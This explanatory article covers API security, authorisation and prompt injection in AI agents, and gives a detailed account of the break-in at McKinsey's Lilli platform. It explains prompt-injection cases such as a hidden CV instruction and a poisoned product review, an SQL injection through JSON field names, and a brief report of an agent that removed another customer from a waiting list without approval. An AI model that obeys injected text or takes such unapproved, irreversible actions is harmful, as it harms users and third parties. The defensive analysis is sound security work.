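# Insecure APIs, unauthorised access and agent function abuse in AI systems

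## How AI systems are connected, and where access is checked

A deployed AI system consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it. The model takes in text and produces text. Other programs receive the user's request, fetch the records the model needs and carry out the actions it proposes. These programs communicate through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data or actions from another. Insecure APIs, unauthorised access and agent function abuse are failures of this surrounding software. An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal by calling tools and acting on the results. Agent function abuse means getting an agent to use one of its permitted functions for someone who is not entitled to the result. An attacker may deceive the model to do this, but often doesn't need to.

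Governments have begun to treat these risks as a separate security issue. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes agents already in use in critical infrastructure and defence. According to the news site TechInformed, the agencies warn that an agent with too many privileges can increase the damage from a single compromise.

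### The parts around the model

An online shop might have a support agent on its website. The customer sees a chat box. The shop's own program, called the application, runs behind it, handling logins and keeping track of conversations.

The chat box reaches the application through an API. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes an API as a collection of endpoints. Each endpoint is an address that accepts one kind of request, so the shop might have one for sending a chat message and another for listing old conversations. An API gateway usually sits in front of the endpoints. It matches each request to its endpoint, applies rules such as login checks and rate limits, and passes the request to the program that handles it.

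The application also has a database that stores the conversations and often the system prompt. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the application places before every conversation, covering the agent's manner, rules and tools. Anyone who can read the database can see what customers typed in confidence. If the system prompt is stored there, anyone who can write to the database can change the agent's instructions for every later customer.

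The shop rents its model from an outside provider, which charges by use. To call the provider's API, the shop needs an API key, a secret string that gives access to anyone who holds it, so a thief who copies the key can run up a bill in the shop's name. Larger organisations often use an AI gateway, which passes requests to several model providers and stores the keys for all of them. An attacker who breaks into the gateway can therefore steal many keys at once. Unlike an API gateway, which controls requests coming into an organisation's systems, an AI gateway handles requests going out to model providers.

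The model can access the order book only through tool servers, which are programs that offer functions such as looking up an order or changing an address. These servers now often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data.

An agent is a loop built from these parts. The application sends the model the system prompt, the conversation so far and a description of each tool. The model produces either a reply for the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and its inputs. Software carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a reply with no further call. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes such a system as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T its tools, E the environment they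 run in and P the authority available to the agent. Goel attributes the risk mainly to P, when it exceeds what the task needs and accompanies every tool call.

### One request, from the chat box to the order system

Suppose a customer, Maria, asks the agent to send order 5120 to her new flat. Her browser sends the message to the chat endpoint with an access token, a credential that the shop issued when she logged in and that expires after an hour. The first check is authentication, which establishes who is making the request. The application confirms that the token is genuine, still valid and Maria's. Without this check, anyone who finds the endpoint's address can use the agent and the systems it connects to. Chandramouli and Butcher list several ways this happens in practice, including tokens that are sent with the request but never checked. They also describe test endpoints that never had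 a security review and old endpoints that were left running after they were replaced.

Next, the application fetches Maria's earlier messages using the conversation number sent with her request, 88. Her login does not establish whether she may see that conversation, so the application also needs authorisation, which means checking whether a party may do what it has requested. Maria may open only her own conversations. If the application skips this check, she can change 88 to 89 and read a stranger's chat. Security engineers call this flaw broken object-level authorisation, or insecure direct object reference (IDOR).

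The flaw is much older than AI agents. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), an advisory from the US cyber security agency CISA and American and Australian partners, cites a US financial company that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files in 2019. According to the advisory, the flaw persists because each application has its own rules about who owns what, so no standard library can supply the check, and because attackers can search for gaps automatically. Long random identifiers make guessing harder, but the agencies caution against relying on them for security. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* recommends a safer approach for developers: take the identifier from the user's login session and ignore the one in the request.

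The application then calls the model through the AI gateway. The gateway should check which program is calling and which keys that program may use. If it checks neither, anyone who can reach it over the network can spend the shop's money and may be able to extract the keys. Chandramouli and Butcher want stricter checks than usual on any system that handles credentials for many parties. Alternatively, they suggest splitting the system so that each application has its own small gateway holding a single credential.

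The model now produces a tool call to change the address on order 5120. The call doesn't prove that the order is Maria's, since she may have typed someone else's number or the model may have copied hers wrongly. The tool server therefore has to check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, and it must take her identity from the login session, never from the model's output. Without this check, a customer could use the chat to redirect anyone's parcel.

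To make the change, the tool server contacts the order system with its own token. The token's scope is the set of actions and data it permits, so a token for editing delivery addresses cannot issue a refund, even if the model proposes it. Narrow scopes are one way to follow the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task needs. The address tool, for instance, has no access to card details. Scoped tokens also work between companies. With OAuth, the common standard for letting one application act for a user in another, Maria could let a delivery app read her calendar without giving it her password.

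Chandramouli and Butcher argue against checking access only at the outer gateway and trusting everything inside, as many older systems do. They say every hop, including internal ones, needs encryption and four further controls: authenticating the calling program, authorising it, authenticating the end user, and authorising that user for the particular record. Even though only the shop's own programs can reach its order system, the system should confirm both that the address tool is calling and that it is calling for Maria. If it checks only the program, one mistake anywhere upstream exposes every order.

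The order record then goes back to the model, and its fields need checking too. Maria is allowed to see her order, but the record may also contain a note from the fraud team. Chandramouli and Butcher call it insufficient authorisation when the check on the record succeeds but the record holds fields that the user should not see. Once the note is in the model's input, the model may repeat it in the reply.

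Each of these checks is software and can break. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* describes designs that respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options, such as the most permissive access rules. If the shop's permission service times out and the tool server changes the address anyway, the check has failed open. The safe alternative is to refuse the change until the service recovers. This annoys some customers during an outage, which helps explain why people build systems that fail open.

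### The confused deputy

A program can pass an authentication check, hold a valid credential and still do harm on behalf of the wrong person. The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, recorded statistics on its own use in a file in its home directory. So that it could write that file, the engineers gave it permission to write to anything in the directory, which also held the company's billing records. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

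The compiler overwrote the file on the customer's instruction, which the customer could not have done directly. This makes the compiler a confused deputy: a program with more authority than its caller that is led to use that authority on the caller's behalf. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds them inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write to the system directory, but some users had legitimate reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but that was not the only sensitive file. The compiler's code was correct until someone added the licence.

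Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using. The engineers first let it switch between the two, so that a request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would fail. Other programs soon turned out to need more than two sources of authority. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would then pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and could pass only a capability they already held.

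An agent that serves many users with one powerful credential has the same structure. Suppose the shop's support agent holds a token that can edit every order. Maria supplies an order number, as the Tymshare customer supplied a file name, and the agent uses its own authority to act on it. The order system receives a valid request from a trusted program, but it cannot check whether the order is Maria's because nothing in the request identifies her. Goel describes the same situation inside a company, where an assistant for software developers runs under company-wide credentials. An employee who isn't allowed to access a code repository can get its contents by asking the assistant, even though every component works as intended.

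As with the compiler, the remedy is that the agent should act on the authority of the user it serves, and the system that holds the data should be able to check whose authority that is. How to do this for agents is still partly unresolved. NIST (2026) collected public comments early that year on how organisations should identify and authorise agents.

### Prompt injection, and two separate questions

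Hardy's compiler did exactly what its code specified, but a language model is less predictable because the text it processes can change what it does. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate never logs in to the system. Security researchers call this form indirect because the hidden line reaches the model inside a document that the recruiter supplied.

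David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never confuses them. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and documents in the same stream and predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything that came before. Training and filtering make a successful attack less likely, but David C doubts that they will ever rule it out, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the model's input could use every tool the model can call, and to limit those tools with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement.

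This advice separates the question of whether the model was fooled from the question of whether the system permitted the harmful action. Accounts of AI incidents often treat the two as one. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, where they classify prompt injection as misuse of tools and confused deputies as an access control risk.

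Whether the model is fooled and whether an unauthorised action succeeds are separate questions. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a product review, and the support agent, reading the review for Maria, tries to redirect a stranger's order. The model has been fooled, but the call fails if the tool server checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. Suppose instead that Maria types a stranger's order number and asks for the change. The request looks routine, and the only deception is the false number. Without an ownership check, the parcel is redirected, even if the model is perfectly resistant to prompt injection.

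An agent can cause harm without an attacker. In an August notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its own user's task. The user had not explicitly approved the step, and the agent could not undo it. The agency treated this as unintended behaviour, in which an agent finds a shortcut to its goal. But the agent also acted on another person's record, which ownership checks are meant to prevent.

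Such a check would not stop the hidden instruction in the review from redirecting Maria's own order to the attacker's address. Every check on the route would succeed because she is logged in, the order is hers, and the tool may change addresses. For this case, David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. An agent reading a stranger's review would then be unable to change addresses until it had finished with the review. The rule is awkward to apply because the review stays in the conversation after the agent has read it, and a support agent that could never act after reading outside text would be of little use.

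## How often these failures are reported, and how far the counts can be trusted

No published survey appears to confirm the claim that insecure APIs, unauthorised access and agent function abuse together make up the most commonly reported kind of attack on AI systems. To confirm it, a survey would have to group all three in one category and find that this category was reported more often than other kinds of attack. The closest figures support only the narrower claim that organisations with a breached AI system most often trace the breach to the software around the model. Even this claim depends on a small sample and on how the researchers defined their categories.

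### The closest published figures

The best-documented figure comes from IBM (2026), which sponsored and analysed a study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The study covers 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% of them reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The two most common causes, at 27% each, were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, and cloud misconfiguration affecting AI workloads (wrong settings on rented computers or storage, such as a database accidentally left open to the internet).

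A year earlier, Kessem (2025) reported in *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* that 13% of 600 organisations, or about 78, had experienced an attack on their AI models or applications, compared with at least 120 in the 2026 study. Some of the increase may reflect wider use of AI, since more companies would have AI applications that could be breached.

These groups are small for ranking causes. If about 120 organisations had an AI breach, 27% of them is about 32. Even in a random sample of 120, chance could move the 27% by eight percentage points either way. IBM's press release gives no percentages for the lower-ranked causes, so it is unclear how far ahead the top cause is.

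IBM's category also only partly matches the claim. It includes insecure APIs, but also compromised plug-ins, which can enter a system through a tampered software package even when every access check works. Agent function abuse does not clearly fit the category. For example, if a support agent uses a working API to redirect a stranger's parcel, the fault may be a missing ownership check, and a respondent might not describe the API as compromised.

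A survey by Akamai (2026), which sells API security products, comes closer to the wording of the claim. In it, 42% of respondents attributed incidents to APIs that power AI applications, agents and language models. For public sector organisations, Akamai ranks attacks on AI-linked APIs as the most common type of incident, ahead of access-control problems. But the ranking covers only API security incidents, so it doesn't compare API attacks with other attacks on AI systems. The claim would also combine these two categories, which Akamai lists separately. Adding them together would count some incidents twice, because an AI-linked API can also lack an access check.

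API incidents are so common that some overlap with AI is almost inevitable. According to Akamai, 87% of respondents had at least one in the previous 12 months, up from 78% in 2022. Misconfiguration was the leading cause, which agrees with IBM's result.

### OWASP's vote and its incident record

Surveys depend on what respondents noticed and are willing to disclose. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, used a different method for its 2026 list of the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. Hundreds of security practitioners contributed to the list (OWASP, 2026). Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone, but for this one OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms.

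The project's founder, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that automated classifiers then sorted the 6,639 records that had enough detail. The other 1,075, about 14% of the total, were left out. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter, because the project leaders wanted to prevent a single unusual year of data from overriding the vote.

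Prompt injection came first in OWASP's top ten, as it had in the previous editions. It would have missed the list if ranked on incident numbers alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Excessive agency, OWASP's term for the risk that an AI application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. It is the entry closest to agent function abuse, although it also covers agents that cause damage without any attacker.

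Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells application security testing, describes excessive agency as the entry where the vote and the incident data agree most clearly. Elsewhere, the post describes sensitive information disclosure, which came second, in the same way. Neither passage gives the number of incidents behind each entry. The data therefore seem to support ranking excessive agency highly, but they do not show that it is the most common failure.

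The heavy weight on the vote probably decided first place, but OWASP must have done something other than average the ranks, perhaps using the size of each vote instead of its rank. If it had averaged the ranks, with the vote counting three times as much as the incidents, prompt injection would score 3.5, because it came first by vote and at best eleventh by incidents. Sensitive information disclosure would score 2 and take the lead if it came second on both. There was clearly still a large gap between opinion and incidents.

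A vulnerability database lists flaws found in particular products, each usually with a public identifier called a CVE. Some of these flaws led to attacks, but researchers may have reported others before anyone exploited them, so the number of entries is not a count of incidents. Such databases are better suited to flaws with an identifiable location and a fix, such as a missing login check, than to prompt injection, which arises from how language models process text and cannot be removed by updating one product.

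OWASP attributes the low count to what it calls the "defense effect". In a passage that Infosecurity Magazine quotes, it writes, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." If OWASP is right, the low count is not a reason for companies to reduce their defenses.

The explanation is plausible, but the incident data cannot confirm it. The count would also be low if attackers seldom used prompt injection because easier routes were open, or if the classifiers filed injection cases under their consequences, such as leaked data. Most companies also defend against other risks by requiring logins and restricting permissions, so defences would have to reduce prompt injection more than unauthorised access to explain the difference in rank. To test that, researchers would need to know how many attempts defenders blocked, or compare systems that have defences with similar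 systems without them.

Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' prompt injection techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If he is right, better models are unlikely to account for the low count, but limits on what a model can do after a successful injection might. When the tool server blocks a tool call produced by an injected instruction, no harm follows and nobody files a report. The defence effect would then be real, but much of it would come from ordinary access checks.

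Some evidence comes from undefended systems. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes a honeypot, a decoy that records attackers' actions, which imitated an exposed server running language models. The first uninvited traffic was mostly read-only requests for details about the server and its models, and visitors also tested whether the endpoints required a login. Some tried to run their own code on the machine to mine cryptocurrency, or to reach its stored credentials. Others targeted the models, and one attack changed a model's system prompt so that the model would ask users for money.

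Nobody was defending the decoy, so defences could not have hidden any attacks. But the design favoured attacks on infrastructure, because an intruder who can send commands to a server without logging in has no need to hide an instruction in a document and wait for an agent to read it. The study is good evidence that attackers look for unprotected endpoints, but not of how often prompt injection would succeed against a company's support agent.

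Votes and incident counts differed in the other direction for misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom but the incident data put near the top. It finished seventh. Opinion surveys can differ even more from what companies experience. Markovic (2026), in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*, reports on a PwC survey of 3,934 business and technology leaders, whose main worries about AI are the three threats in the title. Because their answers describe fears, they cannot establish which attacks occur most often.

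### How the choice of categories changes the winner

Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025 about attacks in the previous 12 months. Deepfake attacks were reported by 62%, attacks on AI applications through their prompts by 32%, and attacks on the infrastructure of generative AI applications by 29%. Deepfakes are the most commonly reported "AI-related attack" if the term includes attacks carried out with AI. Among attacks on AI systems themselves, prompt attacks were reported by about nine more respondents than infrastructure attacks.

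Many published figures mix attacks on AI with attacks that use it. IBM classes one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled, but these mostly involve deepfake impersonation and malware, and the target may not run any AI itself. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* reports on a survey whose categories include deepfakes (37%) and sensitive data leaked to or through AI services (32%). The second of these could include an employee pasting a confidential document into a chatbot, with no attacker involved.

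Counts limited to attacks on AI systems can still favour prompt-based attacks. Adversa AI (2025), a company that sells AI security testing, attributes 35.3% of documented incidents to prompt-based exploits. The company's press release, reproduced by CIO Influence, mentions 17 case studies, and six out of 17 is 35.3%. In a dataset that small, moving one case to another category would change the result by almost six percentage points.

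The same press release attributes most breaches to improper validation, infrastructure gaps and missing human oversight. This is compatible with the 35.3%, because an incident can be classified by method of entry or by the check that was missing. For example, if an attacker enters a system through a prompt and succeeds because the software behind the model failed to check the resulting request, the incident can be counted either as prompt injection or as one of the failures in the claim.

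*aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a system for authorising agents' actions, takes the second approach. It examines 11 case studies of agents from a collection called Agents of Chaos and classifies seven as failures of identity or authorisation, in which the agent trusted a message, a document or another agent and took an action that no authorised person had requested. By that definition, obeying an instruction hidden in a document is an authorisation failure, so much of what Adversa counts as prompt-based would fall into this category instead.

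David C's advice to limit a model's tools with ordinary software supports classifying these cases as authorisation failures, since a better permission check could often have prevented the harm. The argument is weaker when the user is allowed to take the action, as when a hidden instruction redirects Maria's own parcel. Calling that an authorisation failure obscures the fact that the model followed text it should have treated as data.

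Counts can vary greatly with how broadly their categories are defined. Wallarm, an API security company, tied 99% of 439 AI-related vulnerabilities directly to APIs, according to BetaNews' *AI use drives APIs to become the main attack surface*. The total includes injection flaws, misconfigurations and memory errors. Most AI products communicate with their models through an API, so a category that includes any flaw connected with one will contain nearly everything. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counted 2,130 AI-related vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, up 34.6% from the previous year. Neither figure shows how many of the flaws attackers used.

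IBM's tie at 27% depends on a similar choice, because IBM put APIs, applications and plug-ins in one category. If IBM had listed them separately, cloud misconfiguration would have ranked first alone, unless every case in the shared category concerned just one of the three. Combining that category with cloud misconfiguration under "surrounding systems" could have brought the total to 54%, less any overlap. The claim about insecure APIs, unauthorised access and agent function abuse also groups three kinds of failure and compares them with single kinds such as prompt injection, which makes the group more likely to rank first.

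### The 92% figure and the missing base rate

Kessem reports that 97% of the organisations with an AI-related security incident in the 2025 study lacked proper AI access controls, which appears to show that such controls prevent attacks. The figure circulating for 2026 is 92%, but neither IBM's press release for that year nor the web page for its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) contains a figure for access controls.

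Even if 92% of organisations that suffered an AI breach lacked controls, that alone would not show that missing controls make a breach more likely. That also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all organisations, breached or not, that lack such controls. Suppose that, out of 1,000 organisations, 600 lack controls and 200 suffer an AI breach. If 92% of the breached organisations lack controls, then 184 lack them and 16 have them. The breach rate is then about 31% (184 out of 600) without controls and 4% (16 out of 400) with them.

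An organisation without controls would be nearly eight times as likely to suffer a breach. The comparison reduces to a short formula. If c is the share of breached organisations without controls and q is the share of all organisations without them, the relative risk is

[c / (1 − c)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]

With c at 92% and q at 60%, this gives 11.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 7.7. The overall breach rate cancels out, so the result depends entirely on the base rate once c is known. Keeping the other assumptions and changing only the base rate gives very different answers:

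| Organisations without controls | Breach rate without controls | Breach rate with controls |
|---|---:|---:|
| 60% | 31% | 4% |
| 80% | 23% | 8% |
| 92% | 20% | 20% |
| 97% | 19% | 53% |

If 92% of all organisations lack controls, the breached ones are typical and the controls make no visible difference. If the share is 97%, organisations with controls are breached more often, which could happen even if the controls work, for instance because organisations install them when they have more AI systems to protect.

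IBM's published pages do not include the 60% figure. The nearest is Kessem's 63% for 2025, but it concerns organisations with no policies for governing AI or preventing staff from using unapproved AI tools. A company can have such policies without technical checks on what its agents can reach, and the reverse is also possible. Using 63% in the calculation with the other 2025 figures would give breach rates of about 20% and 1%. Those rates would look plausible but be meaningless, because the calculation would treat a missing policy as a missing technical check.

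All 602 organisations in the 2026 study had suffered a breach of some kind, so the 20% figure for AI breaches applies only to breached organisations. The rate among organisations in general could be much lower. The study also excludes any company whose access controls stopped every attack, so it lacks the evidence that would best show controls working.

IBM could improve the comparison by publishing how many of the 602 organisations in its sample lacked AI access controls. Researchers could then compare organisations that had an AI breach with those that had only other breaches. But the second group would still be a poor substitute for ordinary companies, because generally weak security may have put them in the sample. A stronger study would record the controls at a broad range of organisations, then track which ones suffered breaches. It would also have to account for differences in size,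 AI use and overall security.

Hindsight may also inflate the figure. Kessem says the organisations lacked "proper" controls, and a security manager whose AI system has just leaked data is unlikely to call its controls proper. The sample is also small. In 2025, 3% of about 78 affected organisations had proper controls, which is only two or three organisations. How access controls work is a better argument for them than this figure.

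### Self-reporting and sponsorship

Estimates of how many organisations have had an AI security incident vary widely. Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security, surveyed 2,800 executives and security practitioners, and 99% reported at least one attack on an AI system in the past year, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *aiAuthZ* cites another survey in which 88% had a confirmed or suspected incident involving an AI agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that nearly half had an agent-related incident.

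Much of the variation comes from what respondents count. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, adopts an international standard that defines an attack as an attempt to damage, steal or gain unauthorised access to an asset. By that definition, a company has been attacked if an automated scanner tried to log in and failed. IBM counts breaches, so its much lower figure does not contradict Palo Alto's. Including suspected incidents raises the total further.

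The counts also depend on which companies are surveyed. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* that only a quarter of companies run agents on APIs, and that four in ten have yet to work out how those agents should log in. Companies without agents cannot suffer agent function abuse, so a survey of all companies could find it rare even if it were common among those that use agents. Its share could also rise quickly as more companies adopt agents.

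Many organisations also lack the means to detect these failures. In a survey covered by SecurityBrief Asia, 21.1% of respondents could not tell whether staff were using unapproved tools to build agents. Even among those who felt very confident that they could prevent unauthorised access to data through AI, 72% had experienced such an incident in the past 12 months, as had 62% of those who felt extremely confident.

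Some of these failures are probably missed more often than others. A thief who uses a company's API key can run up a large bill, which the finance department may notice. An agent that changes the wrong customer's address uses a valid credential and a permitted function, so its log entry can look routine. Surveys may therefore undercount agent function abuse, although they could undercount prompt injection for the same reason.

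Commercial interests affect the counts too, and the leading risk often matches what the sponsor sells. Akamai and Wallarm emphasise APIs, and Adversa emphasises prompts. Palo Alto concluded, according to Cybersecurity Dive, that better cloud security could prevent many of the attacks. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance survey, which reports that agents often exceed their intended permissions. OWASP also has commercial sponsors. None of this shows that a company invented its results. A sponsor has more influence over the questions and how the answers are grouped, and those choices can determine in advance which risk ranks first. IBM sells a wide range of security products, so it has less reason to favour one cause, but it still benefits if breaches appear frequent and expensive.

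News coverage can then make a survey look like an incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents. One entry, *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026), covers a report in which 32% of organisations had experienced API-related breaches. According to the entry's explanation, the article does not describe a specific AI incident. A researcher who counted the monitor's entries could still count this one as an incident, alongside any actual breaches that the survey's respondents had in mind.

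For agents, *Beyond Predictable Paths* finds an extensive academic literature but relatively few documented incidents in working systems. There are too few detailed accounts to calculate how often each failure occurs. The accounts are useful because they record the sequence of events, including where a request entered, which credential it used and which check should have stopped it.

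## McKinsey's Lilli: an internal AI platform with unprotected endpoints

The consultancy McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023 as an AI assistant for its staff. Consultants use it to ask questions, analyse documents and search decades of the firm's research. Lilli finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, more than 70% of the firm's roughly 43,000 employees used it and sent over 500,000 prompts a month.

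CodeWall is a London start-up that sells AI agents that test companies' defences by attacking them. On 28 February 2026, its agent broke into Lilli's production database from the open internet without a password. CodeWall says the agent had full read and write access within two hours. The agent went in through the API, so it did not need to manipulate Lilli's model.

### From the API documentation to the database

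The agent started with only a domain name. It found that Lilli's API documentation was public and described more than 200 endpoints. Most required a login, but 22 accepted requests from anyone. One of the 22 saved users' search queries to the database and had a flaw that let the sender of a request add their own database commands.

Most business databases take commands in a language called SQL. To look up a customer's balance, a program sends a command that names the table, the columns and the customer. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that SQL injection, the flaw in this endpoint, is possible when a program builds the command by joining pieces of text, including whatever the user typed.

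The usual defence is a parameterised query, which keeps commands and data separate. The programmer writes the command in advance, with a blank for each value. The database interprets the command before filling in the blanks, so it treats a customer name containing SQL as plain text and finds no matching customer.

Lilli's programmers had used this defence for the values in a request but not for the field names. Requests to the endpoint were in JSON, a text format in which every value has a field name. For example, a search request might have a field named "query" with the value "steel prices". The endpoint handled "steel prices" safely but pasted "query" straight into the SQL command. Perhaps the programmers expected only Lilli's own web page to send requests, always with the same field names. But anyone who wrote a request by hand could choose different ones.

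The programmers could not have fixed this by parameterising the names too, because a database needs to know which tables and columns a command refers to before it can prepare the command. OWASP recommends an allow-list instead, where the program compares each name it receives with a list of permitted names and rejects anything else. OWASP also calls it a sign of poor design if user input chooses tables or columns at all.

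Error messages helped the agent exploit the flaw. When it sent an unexpected field name, the database returned an error containing that name, which suggested that the text had reached the SQL command. Across 15 attempts, the agent used these errors to work out the structure of the command, until the database began returning live data. Generic error messages would have slowed the agent down but not removed the flaw.

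The agent also found broken object-level authorisation, which CodeWall says it combined with the injection to read individual employees' search histories. It is unclear why the agent needed this second flaw if it could already read the whole database. The injection may have supplied the employee identifiers that another endpoint required, or the histories may have been in a separate system.

Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the problem for more than two years. CodeWall also ran ZAP, a widely used free scanner, which found nothing. Security analyst Kiledjian (2026) finds this plausible in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, because most testing tools put test input in the values and ignore the field names.

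The missing logins should have been much easier to find. McKinsey could have sent each documented endpoint a request without credentials and checked which ones accepted it. Requiring a login on all 22 unprotected endpoints would have kept the agent out by this route. A Lilli user, or someone with a stolen password, could still have exploited the injection flaw, so the endpoint also needed the allow-list.

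CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. CodeWall says McKinsey closed the unauthenticated endpoints the next day, took its development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation.

### What the agent could reach, and what it took

The headline figures were 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. Kiledjian argues that CodeWall's post doesn't clearly distinguish between data an intruder could have reached, data the agent read and data it copied out. The post includes no screenshots of the data and no hashes, digital fingerprints that could help prove someone held a particular file. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the agent retrieved.

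The message figure is probably a count of the messages stored in the database, not of messages the agent copied. A single command can return the number of rows in a table. To copy 46.5 million messages in two hours, the agent would have had to extract almost 6,500 a second through a flaw that it was still working out from error messages. The figure is also plausible as the size of the whole table. CodeWall says Lilli handles at least 500,000 prompts a month. At that minimum rate, with a reply to each prompt, Lilli would have stored about 30 million messages in two and a half years.

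The 728,000 files appear to be file names. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* describes them this way and quotes a person close to McKinsey, who said the files themselves were in separate storage and "never at risk". CodeWall says the database also held a direct download address for each file. An outsider could have used those addresses only if the storage system did not check permissions, and neither company has explained whether it did. CodeWall describes the 57,000 accounts as every employee on the platform, but McKinsey has only about 43,000 employees. Accounts of former staff might make up the difference.

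McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) appeared two days after CodeWall's post. It confirms the vulnerability and says the company fixed it within hours. McKinsey investigated with an outside forensics firm and found no evidence that the researcher, or any other unauthorised third party, had accessed client data or confidential client information.

In its statement, McKinsey does not dispute CodeWall's figures or mention employees' data or the system prompts. CodeWall says that a real employee identifier appeared in the agent's results, which would not count as client data. As Kiledjian points out, both companies could be right. The agent may have counted millions of messages and opened very few. The strength of McKinsey's "no evidence" finding depends on its logs, which the company doesn't describe. Injected commands run under the application's own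 database account, so a log that recorded only the account would show nothing unusual.

There are reasons to believe the main part of CodeWall's account. McKinsey confirmed that there was a vulnerability, and Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to any invented figures, although this doesn't mean it endorsed every figure. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI testing company Promptfoo, also thinks the public record supports the general account of the attack but cannot confirm every count or step.

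CodeWall also had a product to sell, and the post ends with an appeal for customers. Price told the Financial Times that he was the company's only employee. By October it had raised $4 million, according to SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents*, which mentions the McKinsey break-in as a demonstration of the product.

CodeWall reported similar flaws at McKinsey's two main rivals that spring. *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes public documentation for 372 endpoints at Boston Consulting Group, one of which ran database commands for anyone who sent them. *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* reports that the website sent every visitor code containing a username and password, and that CodeWall's agent then found another SQL injection flaw. The two cases make the McKinsey account more believable, but CodeWall is the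 source of all three. It also picked both rivals because it expected them to have made the same mistakes, so its three successes are weak evidence of how common such flaws are.

Whether CodeWall had permission is also disputed. Price told The Stack that CodeWall regarded following McKinsey's disclosure policy as explicit authorisation. McKinsey runs its disclosure programme through HackerOne, a service that connects companies with outside security researchers. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) says the programme covers designated systems, and Kiledjian found no confirmation that Lilli was one of them. Even if it was, permission to look for a flaw may not extend to exploring a live database containing employees' conversations.

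CodeWall presents McKinsey as the agent's own suggestion, but Price told The Stack that he had prompted a model to find high-profile organisations with public disclosure guidelines. Because a person set the criteria, the case differs from those in which AI agents attacked real systems without being asked.

The AI Incident Database lists the break-in as *Incident 1412* because CodeWall reported actual access to a live system. The entry's only source is CodeWall's post. Choda (2026), in *McKinsey AI Platform Hack 2026*, found no report of anyone else exploiting the flaw, so the entry records a security company's test.

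### System prompts in a writable database

Kiledjian and D'Angelo both see the break-in as an ordinary failure of application security, which fairly describes how the agent got in. But an intruder could also have changed Lilli's system prompts, which were in the same database, and that set Lilli apart from an ordinary business application.

CodeWall counts 95 configurations for 12 types of model, including system prompts and other settings. Some later accounts report 95 writable system prompts, which is more specific than CodeWall's description. CodeWall says it could have rewritten the prompts through the injection but does not report changing any.

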